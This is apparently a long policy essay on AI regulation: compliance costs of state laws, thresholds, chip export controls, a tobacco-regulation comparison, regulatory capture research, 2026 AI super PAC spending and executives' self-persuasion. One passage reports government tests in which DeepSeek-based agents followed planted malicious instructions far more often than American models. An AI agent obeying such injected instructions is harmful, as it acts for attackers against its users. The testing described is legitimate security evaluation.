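No published estimate of what these laws cost is very good. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading language models to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. Rinehart opposed the bill, and the draft required regular outside audits, which the final law doesn't.

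These hours would cost roughly $110,000 to $280,000 in the first year at about $100 an hour, the wage a California cost study used for lawyers. The higher figure is less than 0.06 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Even at $1,000 an hour, it would be about 0.6 percent. So a critic's own estimate puts the cost of staff time far below the invented $10 million, though it leaves out auditors' fees and the computing power needed to test a model.

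The California wage comes from Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, which also discusses a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would affect at most 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association replied that this estimate was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

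An agency proposing a rule has a reason to understate its cost, and an industry group has a reason to overstate it. Government estimates can also err in either direction. In a 2018 review that Rinehart cites, Congress's auditors found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

All of these figures concern reporting, which is about all the state laws require. SB 53 makes a large developer explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risks but sets no standard for the assessment, so a company could comply cheaply by doing little and admitting it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that stricter state proposals had failed and that the proposals that became law matched what the industry was already doing.

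### Rivals who could still be hurt

The R Street Institute warns that incumbents can define the legal categories of developer so that the burden falls on other firms. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly place that burden on the incumbents themselves, but they don't protect every competitor from it.

Companies just below a threshold have a reason to stay there, but it is weak at $500 million in revenue, because no company is likely to turn customers away to save a few hundred thousand dollars in paperwork. Counting affiliates' revenue may matter more. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that a developer might have to add its major investors' revenue to its own, in which case a start-up with a rich backer could face the full duties before it had sold anything. But the law defines an affiliate by control, so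 an ordinary minority stake should not count.

The computing threshold is easier to avoid. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that developers may keep models just below the threshold, and that regulators would then have to investigate how companies train them. The threshold can also miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models and almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

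Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. They think a high enough threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. Unlike a revenue threshold, a spending threshold would cover a developer that spends billions before it has any customers. They concede that it would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities became cheap to build.

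Fast followers, which copy the leaders' advances a few months later, would suffer most from delay. Once a follower passes both thresholds, it has the same duties as OpenAI and probably fewer people to carry them out. A disclosure law might help it, since the leaders have to publish frameworks that it can imitate. Mandatory testing before release would be worse for it than disclosure, because a model that is already behind loses value while it waits. The limits on speed that Amodei proposed in 2026 would also be worse.

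SB 53 treats developers of open models like other developers. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft but does not stop them from releasing those models. The trade groups wanted the bill to make clear that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. A law that imposed such obligations would hurt developers of open models much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which can monitor how customers use their models and cut off their access.

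Chinese developers may gain slightly from American safety laws. New York's law applies to any frontier model operating in the state, but the attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Many Chinese models have also fallen below the law's computing threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, its main model of December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of that threshold. If safety laws cost American companies a lot and these competitors nothing, the American companies would be unable to pass the cost on because customers could switch. An American developer that wanted to raise its Chinese rivals' costs would need a different kind of rule.

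### Chinese models and chips

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, in which it described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It suggested that countries with the freest access to American AI technology should prohibit Chinese equipment and models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. TechCrunch reported this as a call for bans. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek, and that it wanted more countries to be able to buy American chips, provided their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

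Even as OpenAI reads it, the proposal would help the company. Data centres abroad would have fewer alternatives to American models, and OpenAI would bear no cost. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, OpenAI would therefore profit from any increase in price.

There is also a security case. Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. OpenAI compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that several countries have excluded from their networks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions the testers planted.

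That is a good reason to keep the model out of a power station's control room, but a weaker one to keep it out of a whole country's data centres. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not send data to China, and a criminal can still download the model after a ban. A narrower rule for government and critical infrastructure would address much of the risk and benefit OpenAI less. Stigler made a similar complaint about the oil quotas.

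Limits on chip exports restrict a rival's supplies. Salop and Scheffman discuss a shop called Klor's, whose larger competitor was accused of persuading manufacturers not to sell to it. If those manufacturers were the most efficient, Klor's would have had to pay more for its stock. Export controls have a similar effect on Chinese developers, except that the government imposes the boycott.

Anthropic has been one of the strongest supporters of these controls. In April 2025 it backed the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and asked for some of the limits to be tighter. It argued that computing power was an important American advantage and that smugglers were already getting chips into China. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May.

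Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, chip controls are more suspicious than disclosure laws, though Jon Decker, in the Washington Examiner, treats both as parts of the same moat around Anthropic. Anthropic has to obey a disclosure law itself, while chip controls burden Chinese developers and the American companies that would have supplied them. The controls may even lower Anthropic's costs, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to other buyers.

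Export controls on chips also have a stronger security case than the restrictions on Chinese models. The US government introduced broad controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gave military reasons for them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests the controls have some effect. Nobody can guarantee that a chip will stay in civilian use after it reaches China, so a narrower rule is harder to design. One possibility is to let Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, where the owner could cut them off.

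Nvidia, the main American seller of AI chips, argues that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. This is a serious objection, and Nvidia has at least as much money at stake as Anthropic. The disagreement depends mostly on how quickly Chinese manufacturers will catch up, which we can't infer from either company's interest.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The closest historical comparison is probably cigarette regulation. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, had supported FDA regulation for years, as had the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and many other health groups. Philip Morris's main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

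The law had advantages for Philip Morris. It restricted advertising, which a challenger needs more than the owner of the best-known brand. It generally required the FDA's permission for new cigarettes but let those already on sale by February 2007 stay on the market. It banned fruit, sweet and clove flavours but not menthol, which the large companies sold. But companies fund the FDA's work under the law through fees based on market share, so Philip Morris got the largest bill.

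Philip Morris did not gain the predicted monopoly. Its share of the cigarette market was about half in both 2009 and 2019, and around 46 percent by 2024, according to the annual reports of its parent company, Altria. Lorillard, which had fought the law, increased its share from roughly 11 percent to 15 percent by 2013, largely because of its Newport menthol brand. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015.

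Market shares are an incomplete test, however. The law might have kept Philip Morris from losing customers, although its share had also been fairly steady for several years before 2009. A company can also gain through higher prices, and Philip Morris's profits from cigarettes rose over the next decade even though Americans bought far fewer of them. But cigarette companies had been raising prices long before the law, because smokers find it hard to quit, so the rise in profits is not good evidence that the law helped Philip Morris.

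The most serious new competitor, Juul, was already selling e-cigarettes before the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016. In 2018 Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, an investment that later lost nearly all its value. A frontier developer that relied on a computing threshold for protection could lose it in a similar way if a new method let rivals build AI with less computing power.

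Philip Morris may have sought regulation mainly for reasons other than hurting its competitors. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) concludes from internal documents that the company wanted regulation to repair its public image, appear legitimate and improve its position in lawsuits. An AI company could want the same things, and could get them from a law that cost its competitors no more than it cost the company.

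## When companies use their influence to get weaker rules

Before Philip Morris supported FDA regulation, it had fought rules on cigarettes along with the rest of its industry. Fighting rules is the more familiar use of political influence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens or prevents regulation that would have served the public. Stigler wrote about industries that acquired rules to keep competitors out, whereas corrosive capture saves companies the cost of rules they dislike.

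In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the other kind. One likely reason is that companies can agree on it more easily. All of them save money when a safety rule disappears, but a barrier to entry helps some companies at the expense of others.

### What a critic has to prove

Carpenter and Moss set the same standard of proof for both kinds of capture. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that the claim could be shown to be wrong. They then have to show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused much of that shift.

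Stigler's standard was much looser. He thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, whatever its supporters had said. Carpenter and Moss object that a rule can benefit a company by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the same rule is good for both the public and the company. They also quote a character of the crime novelist P. D. James, "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive," to argue that a company's motive doesn't prove capture either.

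Some famous cases look weaker by this standard. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers assumed it was protecting existing stations from competition. One chapter of the book finds essentially no evidence that the stations exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and reception good. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest to meeting the standard, but they still find proof of the airlines' intent and action "elusive".

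A company's support for a rule therefore does little to prove capture. Anthropic's backing of SB 53, for example, shows only that the company acted, which is just one of the requirements. The same standard should apply to companies that oppose rules, since helping to defeat a bad bill is not capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down that they are working against the public, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem.

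### What 17 experts feared

Kevin Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a general-purpose AI developer. Most worried about weak rules or none. Only three interviews dealt with companies using AI policy to limit competition, and two of those three experts doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, which is no longer true. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, and that is still a reasonable point.

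In fifteen interviews, people named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. A company sets the agenda when it affects which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. It might argue that regulation would hand victory to China, or hold a workshop for officials on which risks matter most. Companies also publish voluntary safety policies, which can become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

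Agenda-setting is hard to judge by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company with a good argument uses the same channel as a company with a bad one. The experts also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

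The numbers show what these experts worried about, not how often it happens. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random. They also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such channels in 100 news articles. They listed 27 "mechanisms", including lobbying, bribery, hyping technology and "playing victim", and found 249 instances.

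That number depends heavily on how they chose the articles. They picked 25 at random from a set of articles about regulation and capture that researchers had shared with one another in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To find these, they started with about 24,600 search results and kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained words such as "openai", "antitrust" or "policy". They then removed irrelevant articles by hand and sampled the rest.

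Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that the researchers had shared but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent respectively. Labelling the articles took a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

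Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, but they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. That conclusion would need a different kind of evidence. They also count complaints about "red tape" among the narratives companies use to justify capture, but some rules really are red tape. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide for investigators, who could check whether a particular mechanism changed a particular law.

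### Safety as a reason to wait

An industry can also ask for weaker rules in the name of safety. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing networks. A technology may help a company avoid an existing law, or it may help change future laws. Encryption can help a company avoid an existing law. A messaging service that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy, and it also avoids the expense of handing messages over to investigators.

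Yew and Judge's examples of the second include tests of what AI models can do. Writing about California's SB 1047 in 2024, Amodei said the immaturity of such tests "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had told the federal government to concentrate on developing these tests. Yew and Judge argue that this kind of reasoning directs attention towards voluntary standards and makes the companies the authorities on what counts as a good test.

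Amodei's argument could still be right. AI has changed so fast that any tests a law prescribed in 2024 would probably be obsolete by now. Yew and Judge have identified an effect that a company would welcome, which is not evidence that the company intended it. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people, or that the companies' stated reasons are false. A better indication of intent is whether a company drops the argument as the tests improve. Anthropic's June 2026 request for mandatory testing counts in its favour.

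### What companies put in writing

Companies know more about AI than their regulators do, so they might be expected to bury regulators in technical material. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

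Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also point out that the industry has called for "evidence-based" policy while supplying less evidence than others.

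A count of citations is a crude measure, though. A developer that describes its own model doesn't need to cite anybody, and an official may learn more from that description than from 20 footnotes. Tran and colleagues did not study how commenters used their sources or whether regulators took notice. They mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies also make their case in less public ways. Interviewees in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews named advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, as an important channel.

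### The 2026 elections

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four of those interviews, although another expert expected them to become one, and by 2026 they had. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Its backers include a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, such committees aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Stan also describes the committees as backed by OpenAI, but Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) attributes much of the money to an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. Bot Mutiny's page summarises an analysis of campaign finance records by Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

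Anthropic backed the other side with a $20 million gift, announced in February 2026, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress in New York City, Alex Bores. Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature, lost in June.

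Both sides spent money, so we can't tell from one race whether the spending decided the result, and Bores said afterwards that it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But the spending may still have discouraged other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills, because they know what happened to Bores. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which officials would like to serve the public but hold back because they fear retaliation from an industry.

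The general election went badly for the industry's committees. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. The AI super PACs' biggest bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI and cryptocurrency committees together spent $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that they won the races they were always going to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Public First, which had spent money on the other side, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so many of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed would probably have lost whatever they thought about AI.

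Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elections is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters get to approve it. This assumes voters can see who is paying. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges this broke the disclosure rules. A critic could fairly easily show the committees' intent and action, but would find it harder to show that they changed policy, since so many of their candidates lost.

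### Overriding the states

Much of this money was aimed at state laws. The quickest way to remove those is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption has been used to deregulate before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of how regulation corrodes.

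The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026, federal officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. At the time, the administration was considering whether to review powerful new models before their release.

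The pressure on Nebraska and Tennessee would be good evidence of corrosive capture if AI companies had asked for it. But officials who want to beat China, or who dislike regulation, could have acted without being asked. Preemption also doesn't have to weaken regulation. A federal law as strict as California's would protect the public at least as well and spare companies from dealing with 50 state versions. But the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, which was Blackburn's objection.

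### Do the companies want more regulation or less?

This evidence counts against the simplest bootleggers-and-Baptists story about AI, in which the big companies as a group want regulation to keep competitors out. If they did, the industry's largest political fund would be unlikely to spend money opposing state rules. The evidence is still consistent with Yandle's model, which is about the supporters of a particular rule and doesn't assume that a whole industry agrees.

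What a company wants depends partly on its position. As an investor in start-ups, a16z has little use for a barrier to entry. Mistral, a French developer much smaller than its American rivals, wanted an exemption from the EU's AI Act, and one of its co-founders, the former government official Cédric O, lobbied for it. (OpenAI sought lighter treatment in Europe as well.)

A company can also want a single rule that is weak but still burdens its rivals. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study suggested that large companies may want a law that requires what they already do. They would then avoid more expensive requirements, while their competitors had to catch up. If so, critics who say a disclosure law is too weak and critics who say it shields large companies from competition could both be partly right.

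A company's market position does not fully explain which rules it supports. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers and would face similar compliance costs, yet OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in 2026. Attributing both donations to profit requires explaining why the same motive led to opposite choices. The donors may expect different things from regulators, care about different reputations, or disagree about how dangerous AI is.

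### Public expertise and independent money

Critics of capture often recommend deregulation, which is an odd cure for corrosive capture. Moss and Carpenter use a simple sum to show when a captured rule is still worth having. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its ordinary costs, and C the loss caused by the industry's influence. If any net gain is good enough, the public should keep the rule as long as

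B − K − C > 0

Moss and Carpenter call capture "weak" when the rule still does more good than harm and "strong" when it doesn't. Suppose that a law on testing AI models would prevent $900 million of damage a year and cost $200 million. Lobbyists then win an amendment that lets companies choose lenient testers, which cuts the benefit by $400 million. The public still gains $300 million a year, so it should try to remove the amendment and keep the law. If the amendment instead cut the benefit by $800 million, the law would do more harm than good, and Congress should replace or repeal it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

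To counter weak capture, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for the academics, think tanks and auditors who study AI. An agency that can test a model itself, as the federal centre did with DeepSeek's, depends less on what developers tell it. Wei and colleagues also want outsiders to have a say before anyone drafts a bill, while the agenda is still being set.

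Truly independent funding is hard to find. Congress can cut an agency's budget, and companies lobby Congress. Foundations have opinions of their own, as the dispute over Open Philanthropy's fellows showed. Developers can also hire the experts away, and several interviewees expected this to get worse once there are rules to interpret. Even experts who stay in government may not make the rules stricter. The former staffer thought technical staff made congressional offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could be because the staff gave good advice or because they shared the industry's way of thinking.

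### Private regulators

The R Street Institute prefers private governance partly because it thinks public regulation crowds out private alternatives. Under private governance, several organisations would compete to set rules and vouch for the safety of models, and any that did the job badly would lose credibility and then customers. This could work well for risks to a model's users, who have a reason to find out whether it is reliable. It would work less well for a hospital attacked by a criminal using an AI model, because the hospital was not the developer's customer and had no say in who vouched for the model.

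The idea of private regulators for AI partly came from inside the industry. Jack Clark was working at OpenAI when he and Hadfield argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments were too slow and too short of money to keep up with AI. Dean Ball's more recent proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the government a larger role than R Street does. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which developers could choose to join. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

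Banking shows how companies can seek out a lenient regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal form so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would regulate it. The office was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this kind of race to the bottom. They matter a great deal because developers who join would be protected from lawsuits. If a certifier were lax, victims would lose their right to compensation and get very little safety in return, which could leave the public worse off than with no scheme. But without the protection, few developers would have a reason to join. The scheme therefore depends on a government overseer that can recognise a bad certifier, and that overseer would need the technical staff and secure budget that Wei and colleagues recommend.

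## Sincere belief and self-interest in one person

Campaign filings and lobbying records show what AI companies want from governments, but not whether the people who run the companies believe their own warnings. Yandle's predictions don't depend on whether they do, but much of the public argument does, and the people making it tend to assume that an executive is either honest or in it for the money.

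### Four executives

Suppose an executive asks Congress to license frontier AI, and licensing would raise her company's profit by $100 million a year. Her belief is what she thinks is true, for instance that unlicensed models could cause a catastrophe and that licensing would make one less likely. The benefit is the $100 million, which the company gets whatever she thinks. Her motive is whatever leads her to ask. A benefit need not be a motive. Weyerhaeuser, for example, would have profited from the owl limits even if nobody at the company had wanted them.

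At least four kinds of people could make this request. A cynic is lying, because she gives the warning for the money and doesn't believe it. The other three believe the warning, so they aren't lying. A lucky believer stands to gain, but would have asked for the licence even if she gained nothing. A swayed believer thinks the warning is true only because the prospect of gain affected how she weighed the evidence. A believer with two reasons reached her view independently of the money but also wants it, and either reason would have been enough to make her ask.

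If the licence were changed to cost her company $100 million a year while protecting the public just as well, the cynic would oppose it, unless she thought the good publicity was worth more than that. The lucky believer would still support it, although her board might try to stop her.

The swayed believer's response depends on when she learns about the cost. If she had known from the start, she would probably have found the warnings unconvincing. If she learns after years of giving speeches about the danger, she already believes in it, and may keep supporting the licence while the arguments against it gradually look better to her.

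Suppose the believer with two reasons counts the effort of campaigning for the licence as a $10 million cost, and values the public benefit as much as $40 million for her company. Either the public benefit or the profit would justify the effort. But if the licence would instead lose her company $100 million, the total cost would be $110 million, and she would stop. If she valued the public benefit at $150 million, she would continue. Someone who abandons a rule when it becomes expensive may therefore have been sincere, but not have cared enough to pay that much for it. A less demanding test is whether someone still supports a rule when their company would neither gain nor lose money from it.

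| | Licence gains the company $100 million | No gain or cost | Licence costs the company $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynic | Supports it | Stops | Opposes it |
| Lucky believer | Supports it | Supports it | Supports it |
| Swayed believer | Supports it | Supports it, perhaps with growing doubts | Supports it at first, then probably doubts it |
| Believer with two reasons | Supports it | Supports it | Depends on how much she cares |

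Real events rarely change only the cost of a rule. Altman turned against licensing between 2023 and 2025. A cynic might have done the same because licensing had become worth less to OpenAI, but so might someone who had changed his mind about the risks or become more worried about China. The test applies to opponents too. We could ask an investor who says that licensing would hand victory to China whether he would still say so if the licence bound only his start-ups' competitors.

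### People who persuade themselves

Researchers have produced people rather like the swayed believer in experiments, which suggests that she differs from the cynic. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues did so with a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, using a procedure that Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned an extra dollar for a guess within $5,000 of the right answer. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each lost $5,000 of the money at stake for every five minutes without one.

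Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after they had read everything and made their guesses. According to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), the people who learned their side late showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. This is good evidence that having a side changed how people read the testimony. It also suggests that someone who forms a view before having a stake in it may keep that view afterwards.

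The 1997 experiment used the same lawsuit with 98 business students. In pairs given no special instructions, the motorcyclists' guess at the award was on average $21,783 higher than the drivers', and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked the other pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among those pairs, the gap was only $4,676, and 4 percent failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research, because they expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

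These effects may be smaller than they first appeared. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and found an average effect about half the original size. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review, also covers real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. But a union that describes its demands as fair may be bargaining rather than reporting what it believes.

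The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from debating competitions. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements, each favourable to one side, were true, and how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. Debaters could win money for accurate answers.

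The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 points on which side would win other debates. If debaters opposing a motion gave a fact in its favour a 51 percent chance of being true, those proposing it would give it about 58 percent. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments didn't reliably narrow either gap. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect, and much of the difference in factual beliefs remained the next day.

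More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their beliefs about the facts, but no less bias in their predictions of who would win. The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Before the debate, the side they had to argue had no statistically significant effect on how they divided it. Across all three measures, the average effect was about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies.

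### How far this applies to executives

Professionals seem to show this bias too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors knew that the cases were hypothetical, and a real client would presumably put more pressure on them. In further experiments with non-auditors, advisers gave biased valuations of a company even in private reports where the researchers paid them to be accurate, which suggests that they believed their own valuations.

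The bias may also have less to do with money than the term "self-serving" implies. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 law students in a mock Supreme Court argument who had nothing to gain from the real outcome. More than half of those representing the government predicted that it would win, but less than a fifth of those representing the defendant did. Most of the students had learned their side less than an hour earlier. Reminding them to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference. Spamann also cites evidence that such bias continues after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour either side.

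If so, an executive who spends years testifying for a licence could come to believe in it more strongly even if the licence earned her company nothing. Money can also strengthen belief. In an earlier experiment described in *Persuasion and Self Persuasion* (2020), people became more confident about their own test results when they learned they could earn money by persuading others.

Executives have far more at stake than these participants, and much more time to persuade themselves. But the experiments mostly used questions on which people had no settled opinion, while an AI executive may have been thinking about the risks for a decade. A 7-percentage-point shift would matter to someone nearly undecided, but it wouldn't turn a firm sceptic into a believer.

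Executives also choose their companies. Someone who already fears AI might start a company that advertises its caution, then profit when governments take the fear seriously. In that case the belief led to the gain, not the other way round. Experiments rule this out by assigning people to roles at random, but chief executives aren't assigned that way.

Self-interest could bias an AI company's chief executive in either direction about the danger of AI. The company might profit from a licensing requirement, but it also wants customers to trust its product. Its chief executive therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger of other companies' models and to underestimate the danger of the company's own. The beliefs that probably deserve the most scrutiny are that the company is safer than its rivals and that its current practices should be the legal standard.

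### Karpf's argument about Amodei

Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but not that Altman or Musk is. The September 2026 case against Amodei therefore doesn't depend on calling him a liar. Its first three premises are that his concern gives way to his commercial ambition, that his proposals all help Anthropic, and that outside monitoring fails unless a government enforces it. The fourth and broadest is Karpf's claim that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", made in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about the essay. The conclusion is that the frontier needs pacing, but not by Amodei and his peers.

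Amodei's decision not to delay taking Anthropic public would support the first premise if a delay would have made the world safer. But someone who thinks a careful company needs to be at the frontier has a public-spirited reason to raise a lot of money. A lucky believer would go ahead for that reason, and a swayed believer would find the same reason very convincing, so we can't tell from the decision which of them Amodei is.

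The second premise is partly right, since Anthropic probably gains a little when competitors have to copy its tests. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would gain from slowing everyone down. Karpf says Anthropic is currently winning the race, so a slowdown would postpone its revenue but might protect its lead. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way. This prediction is a real-life version of the reversed licence, and it could turn out to be wrong.

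The newsletter adds that the AI industry won't demand harsh penalties for itself. But in June Amodei had asked for government power to block dangerous models, and a developer can lose far more from a blocked model than from most fines. That request is also hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, though the September essay relied partly on commitments by the companies.

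Karpf argues that monitoring fails without state force, and supports this by comparing Anthropic's outside evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001. But American law already required companies like Enron to have an outside audit. The problem was that Enron chose and paid its auditor, so the example supports Karpf's worry about evaluators' salaries better than it supports the claim about state force.

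In *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe an earlier episode at the same firm. Its founder, Arthur Andersen, discovered that a large client was inflating its profits and refused to approve its accounts for any amount of money. Decades later, the firm was telling new employees that it was a business partner to its clients. Private monitoring can work while the person in charge is willing to lose a client, but that willingness is not much to rely on when public safety is at stake.

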